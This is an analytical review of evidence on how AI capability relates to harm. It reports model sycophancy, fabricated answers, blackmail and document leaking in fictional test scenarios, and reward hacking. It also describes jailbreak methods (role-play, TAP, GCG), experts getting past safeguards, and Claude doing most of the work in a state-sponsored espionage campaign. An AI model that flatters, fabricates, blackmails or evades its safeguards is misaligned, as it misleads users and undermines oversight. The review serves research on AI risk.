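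Jailbreaks are a better test of the misuse half of the hypothesis. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. In human-written jailbreaks, the user often asks the model to play a character without rules. TAP uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works, and GCG adds a string of characters chosen by an algorithm. Among base models, which have no training to refuse, attacks succeeded far more often on the more capable models. Among chat models, the relationship was at most about half as strong. Refusal training is a plausible reason for the difference, and if it is the reason, developers can offset some of the effect of capability on misuse. The split hypothesis compares models with the same safeguards, so the base models are arguably the fairer test, and their results support the hypothesis.

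### Sycophancy

The sycophancy questions came from Perez and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In these questions, a user describes themselves, for example as a conservative from Texas, and then asks for the model's opinion on a disputed issue. More capable models more often gave the answer such a person would like to hear.

However, a model can tell users what they want to hear only if it can work out what that is, so a weak model that answers almost at random will appear independent. This may be why base models and chat models had nearly the same correlation, even though only chat models have had training that rewards pleasing answers. A base model that predicts text well can also predict what a Texan conservative would agree with.

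The conclusion also depends on how one classifies sycophancy, which gets worse with capability. If sycophancy is an error, it is an exception to the first half of the split hypothesis, that greater capability reduces harm from errors. If it is competent pursuit of the wrong aim, it supports the second half, that greater capability increases harm from misuse and misaligned goals. There are few borderline cases, but sycophancy's correlation with capability is large enough to matter.

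### Limits of the study

All 26 models were freely downloadable chat models from 2023 and early 2024, and they are old and small by the standards of 2026. When Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o in a separate comparison, it scored clearly above every one of them, and several generations of models have been released since. A trend among weak models may not continue among strong ones, as Bostrom's story of the trucks and the sandbox illustrates.

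The 26 models are also not fully independent evidence, because eight belong to one Qwen series and differ mainly in size. If the developers of that series did something unusual in safety training, it would affect nearly a third of the sample.

The correlations may reflect differences in safety training as well as in capability. Ren and colleagues found similar correlations with the amount of computing used in training, but that doesn't separate the two causes, because capability rises with computing. To separate them, researchers would have to train models of different sizes with identical safety training.

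### Whether the signs still hold

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest on newer models. It measures capability by averaging scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. But Ren and colleagues had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. They had found that its capabilities correlation was 78%.

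To test resistance to jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues gave each model 50 forbidden requests using three published templates. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and resistance was 8%. When they added newer models, for a total of 41, it was 34%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 60%. The rise in correlation could be due to chance, and this isn't a strict replication of *Safetywashing* because the attacks differ. But the earlier negative correlation doesn't appear in these results, and if anything, more capable models now resist simple jailbreaks slightly better.

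Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak documents in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −44%. After 19 more models were added, the correlation was −16% across all 40 and 7% among the 19 alone. The earlier trend may have been real for those models or due to chance.

Their study shows that a small sample of models can produce a strong correlation by chance. With seven models, two of their safety tests seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. Claims about capability and safety that rest on half a dozen models therefore deserve very little weight.

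The developer seems to matter more than capability. Among the more capable models, some avoided blackmail and leaking in every decision, while one avoided both in only 1% of decisions. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the company behind a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking and over half of that in jailbreaks. These figures are rough because each company contributed only a few models. They are consistent with the view that developers can change a model's propensities separately from its abilities.

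Scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), another safety benchmark, also vary widely, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning didn't seem to help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 of the company's non-reasoning V3.2. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores, but only because their providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores don't show how the models would behave without the filters. Such filters do provide protection, though they may also block harmless requests.

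Some tests make weak models look safe because the models fail at the harmful tasks. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, gives a model with access to tools a harmful multi-step task and counts an unsuccessful attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models but the second-lowest score on graduate-level science. Its safety score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

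Nobody seems to have repeated the sycophancy test across dozens of recent models, so the newer evidence comes mostly from individual companies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, which the company partly blamed on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o's general ability rose and fell that week, so the training must explain the change. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophantic answers in 14.5% of test cases for GPT-4o and 5.2% for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI was testing its own models, but this is a case of a more capable model flattering less. Developers therefore seem able to train against the tendency behind the old correlation of −67%, though there is no good evidence on whether most of them have.

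### When models stopped declining

Most of the tests in *Safetywashing* treat each answer as right or wrong. In real use, a model can also say it doesn't know, which is often the best answer available. A model can get more questions right while saying this less often.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open research project BLOOM. The models answered addition, anagram, geography and science questions, and did small office tasks such as reformatting a list of drugs. The researchers classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

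Larger models and models with instruction training gave more correct answers, as expected. They also gave more incorrect answers because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Some of the LLaMA and BLOOM models come in pairs, with and without instruction training, which let Zhou and colleagues separate the effects of size and training. The versions with instruction training avoided far fewer questions and gave far more incorrect answers. Among models without instruction training, larger ones gave considerably more incorrect answers than smaller ones.

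Models that could solve very difficult problems still failed some that people found easy, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Models were also hardly more likely to avoid answering a question far beyond their ability than one within it.

Zhou and colleagues counted both honest refusals and text that wasn't an answer at all as avoidance, and the early models often produced the second kind. Part of the apparent decline in caution is therefore a decline in meaningless text. Admissions of ignorance made up more of the avoidance in trained models, but not consistently, and not by enough to make up for the overall fall. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* reports that José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature* that models now answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also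 more incorrect".

An invented example with 100 questions shows how both can rise at once:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Newer and eager | 55 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Newer and cautious | 55 | 5 | 40 | 11% |

The eager version is more accurate than the older one, 55% against 40%, but gives twice as many wrong answers. It declines 35 fewer questions, for a net increase of 15 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The cautious version is also 55% accurate but gives an eighth as many wrong answers as the eager one, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

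The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports a similar pattern. The reasoning model o1 answered 47% of questions about public figures correctly and made something up in 16%, while its successor o3 was right in 59% and made something up in 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims, and so more true ones and more false ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse, with 36% correct and 48% fabricated, which OpenAI attributed to its more limited world knowledge. The o4-mini result fits the split hypothesis, since a weaker model made more errors, but the o3 result is hard to reconcile with it because a more capable model fabricated about twice as often as o1.

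### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model makes up. They begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't deduce a person's birthday from other facts, and if that birthday appears only once in its training text, the model has little basis for distinguishing it from a plausible false date. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

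Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to stop base models from making things up because of how benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never scores worse on average. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will rank above a model that declined to answer all of them. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score will tend to pick the one that guesses.

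Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

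The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but benchmarks may not be the main cause. People who use chatbots may also dislike being told that the model doesn't know, and scoring tests differently wouldn't change that. The remedy also requires a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy, and in *Safetywashing* that property had little connection with capability.

### The newest measurements

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a model that declines every question scores zero. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right, as in the last column of the invented example.

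People easily misread that rate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that this doesn't mean 91% of its answers were false. For the larger Gemini 3 Pro, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of the total. Gemini 3 Pro closely resembles the eager version in the table.

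In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Artificial Analysis had made the new version harder by removing questions that most models could already answer, so the improvement is real and probably larger than the difference in scores.

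OpenAI's models also improved sharply on the earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. For a model that gets 55 questions in 100 right, that would reduce wrong answers from 41 to 23. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. The 4.2% and 51% rates can both be correct if they come from different tests, so a reader needs to know which test each came from to interpret them.

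The most knowledgeable model is usually not the one that fabricates least. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When MiniCPM5-1B couldn't answer a question correctly, it almost never gave a wrong answer, so a model evidently doesn't need to be very capable to avoid making things up.

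On the November version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about half the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

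Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone looking for ideas to check later. Carbon would be much safer for a patient asking about a drug dose.

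These results partly support the claim that greater capability reduces errors. The best models of late 2026 answer more questions correctly than those of 2025, and some also give far fewer wrong answers. But accuracy rose fairly steadily, while models' tendency to say they didn't know instead of answering wrongly fell for several years, then recovered in some companies' models after people began to measure it. The second trend seems to result from what developers trained for. The benchmark also contains only short questions with definite answers, and a model working on a long task can fail in other ways, such as by producing inconsistent results across attempts.

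### Errors that users don't notice

A wrong answer does less harm if the user notices it. Users don't need to check "I don't know" or the nonsense that early models often produced, but they do need to check a fluent, specific answer to find out that it is false. The change Zhou and colleagues describe therefore replaced obvious failures with ones that users have to detect.

In a second experiment, participants judged whether models' answers to questions were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. They caught enough errors to make the models safe to rely on only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They could recognise hard questions but still accepted too many wrong answers to them. Most participants weren't experts, so a chemist checking chemistry would presumably do better, but people often consult chatbots on subjects they can't check.

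Better accuracy may make this worse, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about industrial operators. Someone who has seen a model answer 20 questions correctly has less reason to check the next answer. As models learn to answer the easier questions, a larger share of the remaining errors will be on questions few users can answer themselves.

Suppose users of the older version in the invented example notice half of its 20 wrong answers, so ten go unnoticed. If the eager version's answers are more convincing and users notice only a quarter of its 40 wrong answers, 30 go unnoticed. Harm from errors has tripled even though the eager version is more accurate. With the cautious version, at most five wrong answers could go unnoticed, even if users checked nothing. But it would also decline 40 questions in every 100, and users who find that annoying can switch to a chatbot that always answers.

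## Misuse: experiments and field evidence on what AI adds for attackers

A model that can explain how to do something dangerous has not yet harmed anyone. Four things have to come together first:

1. Capability: the model can do the task or explain it correctly.
2. Uplift: a particular person does better with the model than with the resources they already had.
3. Safeguards: refusals, filters and limits on access fail to keep the model's help from that person.
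4. Harm: the person goes through with the attack, and it gets past the victim's defences.

Improving a model directly changes only its capability. Uplift also depends on who is asking, since a virologist may learn nothing from advice that would greatly help a student. The developer decides how strong the safeguards are, and harm also depends on how many people want to attack and how well others protect themselves. The hazardous-knowledge scores in *Safetywashing* measured only capability.

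Good safeguards can remove most of the uplift a model gives attackers, but they can't reduce the success rate below what attackers could manage without AI. As an invented example, suppose 5% of would-be attackers succeed using the internet and 10% succeed with a model's help. If safeguards block nine in ten of them from getting that help, those nine use the internet instead, and the overall success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 5.5%.

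### Biology on paper

The first careful studies found very little biological uplift from AI. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

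Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI reached a similar result in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned some of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Both differences could have been due to chance.

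Later models gave people more help. In a trial for the *Claude 4 System Card* (2025), people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The groups were small, but Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested novices. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI help were almost five times as likely as those without it to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus.

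Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Experts using the internet had been scored on four of the task sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently failing to elicit the models' best answers or overruling correct ones.

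These studies used different tasks, participants and scoring, so the rise from almost nothing to fourfold does not establish a trend. It is consistent with better models giving more help on paper.

### The laboratory trial

Growing a virus takes laboratory work as well as a good plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with that work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

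The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose models without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

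The models may still have helped beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that one or two people could have reversed the order of the groups. They calculated that the trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Still, the gain in the laboratory was very probably smaller than the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found at the computer, which lies well outside the pooled range.

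### Why the two kinds of result differ

A novice can copy a model's answer onto a written test, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, and one stage that the model doesn't help with can hold back the whole project. Suppose a workflow has three stages with success rates of 60%, 20% and 50%, so that 6% of people finish. If a model raises only the first rate, to 75%, then 7.5% finish. A trial with 150 participants would be too small to reliably detect that difference, even though the model did help with the first stage.

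Some laboratory skills are tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the people who had models came to see them as less useful, while the people without them became surer that they were missing out.

Besides the lack of tacit knowledge, the models' mistakes were an obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave wrong advice, for example about which materials to use, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often.

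This complicates the split between errors and misuse, because in the summer of 2025 the models' errors were making them harder to misuse. A developer who removes those errors to help honest scientists also makes the models more useful to a poisoner.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the effect of better advice is still a guess. The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory results. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than its predecessor but still had weaknesses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which working scientists used AI heavily but got less help from it with laboratory work.

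Most uplift studies also compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't show how much a better model adds over a worse one. The research organisation METR piloted a more suitable design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), using the harmless task of making AI training software run faster. Participants got either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trial of the same design on a stand-in for dangerous work would test the misuse half of the split hypothesis far more directly than anything published so far.

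### The measured trend in cyber capability

Breaking into a computer requires no manual skill, so a model's test scores should be a better guide to its usefulness here than in attacks that do. AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its test conditions.

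In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

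AISI also tests models on multi-stage attacks against simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It completed the attack on another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

The exact doubling time is uncertain because only six tasks take eight hours or more, and some of the human times are estimates. But it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the direction of the trend is not in doubt. A more serious limitation is that the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

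### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before others had similar tools. Anthropic based this decision on a claim that the model was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

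Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more searching, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If many more people are paid to search, they will find more flaws with any decent tool. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro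 at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

A better test of the model alone came from curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, rated the model as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

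The gain in exploitation is the more important result for the split hypothesis, because finding a flaw is as useful to the software's owner as to an attacker. A working attack can also help the owner by proving that the flaw is real, but its main use is against people who haven't installed the patch.

According to Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real ones by state-level attackers in 2026. In one well-documented case, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also told its operators that it had obtained passwords that did not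 work, another case in which a model's errors hindered an attacker.

The release of GPT-5.5, however, is some evidence against a simple link from capability to harm. The model came close to an early version of Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, and OpenAI released it widely, but, as sceptics told Epoch AI's readers, no catastrophe followed. Still, a couple of months without a catastrophe doesn't prove much, and GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards.

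### Fraud

Fraud is a much more common crime, and the main question is whether AI has made fraudsters better at it or only made fraud cheaper. The most useful experiment is in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024). The researchers emailed 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked a link. A generic message got 12% to click. Personalised messages by human experts got 54%, as did those that an AI system researched and wrote without help.

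The AI system was no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it cost far less to run. Suppose an expert spends half an hour on each email and writes 16 a day. At the same success rate, a program that writes 16,000 a day gets a thousand times as many clicks. Capability mattered until the emails were convincing, since a model that wrote badly would have been useless however little it cost. Beyond that point, a cheaper model might do more damage than a more capable one.

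Some frauds do seem to have needed better technology. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with colleagues who were all deepfakes. This case shows that such fraud is now possible, but not how common it is.

Official statistics can't show how much AI helps fraudsters, because they mostly don't record whether a fraudster used it. In the United States, people reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to the FTC. The number of fraud reports stayed level at about 2.6 million, but the share of people who reported losing money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams would produce this pattern, but so would a shift from petty scams to investment fraud.

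Britain had the same AI tools, but the total stolen there in 2024 was £1.17 billion, almost unchanged from 2023, according to the trade body UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2025* (2025). Cases in which criminals tricked people into sending them money fell by about 20%. British banks had been adding checks on payments, and since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, which gives them a strong reason to stop the payments. The two countries count fraud differently, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if better models were the main cause of fraud, losses should have risen in both.

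### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. People used the technology for sexual abuse while it was still crude, so weak systems were enough to do serious harm. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better models are a likely cause of much of the rise, because realistic AI video was new, while tools for making still images had been freely available for years. Some of the rise may come from more thorough searching.

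The other episode involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of December 2025, it became very easy for users of the social network X to have Grok alter photos that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of the results and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Its definition of "sexualised" was broad and included people in swimwear, but even a fraction of that number would be alarming. Image editors had long been able to make such images, but now a free one with weak safeguards was built into a site with millions of photographs.

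For still images, convenience seems to have mattered more than recent gains in capability, but for video, capability probably mattered more. Once a system is good enough for a particular abuse, the number of people who can easily use it may matter more than further improvement. This suggests that misuse rises more in steps, as models become good enough for each kind of abuse, than smoothly as they improve.

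### How far safeguards have improved

Developers have made their safeguards considerably harder to defeat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one method that uses separate AI programs to screen what users ask and what the model writes. Of 10,000 prompts designed to extract dangerous information, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protected model refused only slightly more ordinary requests. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through every level.

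AISI measured progress in safeguards by how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break will stop curious teenagers and most lone criminals, but not a well-funded group.

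Both results contradict the idea that a more capable model must be easier to misuse. But they apply only where safeguards can detect the danger, and detecting it is much easier in a question about a pathogen than in the persuasive emails that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

### Removing the skill itself

Filters are of little use for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. Its developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi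 K3.

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this erased only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the full version had gained over K3. Most of the hacking skill apparently came with general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. This is unusually direct support for the claim that capability raises the potential for misuse, because Moonshot tried to separate hacking skill from general capability and mostly failed.

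The benefit also depends on competitors, because one company's restraint can't do much for security unless others follow. According to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download that one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking, and Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up a selling point.

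Restrictions on closed models face the same problem with a delay. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the lag is roughly one doubling. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a benchmark of exploiting browser flaws, higher than any earlier open-weight model. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Keeping a model like Mythos Preview from the public therefore gives defenders a head start of several months, after which anyone may be able to download a similar model.

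### Whether defenders can use the time

The first months of Project Glasswing show how hard it is to turn a head start into safety. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. People then had to check the flaws, and in late May The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and 97 repairs.

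A month is a short time to repair software, so the second figure will have risen. The totals are also rough. Anthropic (2026) lowered several of its published counts in November after discovering that many of the reports to maintainers were duplicates. But repair is a real bottleneck, because many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who don't gain any time to fix bugs when a model can produce a thousand reports in a week.

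AI can also help defenders by proving that whole classes of flaw are absent. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for crashes, so it can miss flaws that other inputs would trigger. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all inputs at once, but it used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

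This could matter more than any number of individual repairs, because an attacker gains nothing from searching for a flaw that a correct proof rules out. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has found every flaw of that type. But the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). More generally, Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof covers only what somebody has specified. For example, a program that provably never crashes can still show a stranger your medical records if nobody specified that it shouldn't.

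Defenders probably gain more from AI than attackers where one organisation controls the software and can update every copy. The maker of a web browser, for example, has the source code and can send a repair to most of its users within days. It can also run the best model on each new version before release, so an attacker with the same model starts later and finds fewer flaws.

Hospitals and other organisations that are slow to improve their security are more exposed, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. A model that is good at exploiting flaws shortens the time between the patch and the first attack. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to install patches much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

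In biology, defenders can't distribute a fix as quickly as a software update. AI may speed up vaccine design, but factories still have to make the vaccine and doctors still have to give it to people while the disease spreads. Defenders have better opportunities earlier, for example when companies that make DNA to order check what customers are requesting. If every supplier carries out these checks, they work as well against a novice with an excellent model as against one with a poor model.

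Banks can use AI to spot suspicious payments, and the British figures suggest that such efforts reduce fraud. Victims of sexual deepfakes have no comparable protection, because the harm begins as soon as other people see the images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but a whole school may have seen them by then.

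## Goal-driven harm: experiments on whether failures become more purposeful

Unlike misuse, goal-driven harm can start with a badly chosen score rather than a person who wants to hurt someone. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, developers score a program's behaviour with a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. A program is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

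### Reward hacking in games and simulations

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

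The program was very good at collecting points, so reward hacking belongs with goal-driven harm rather than error. It did no real damage, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behaviour in published examples as usually benign, though unintended.

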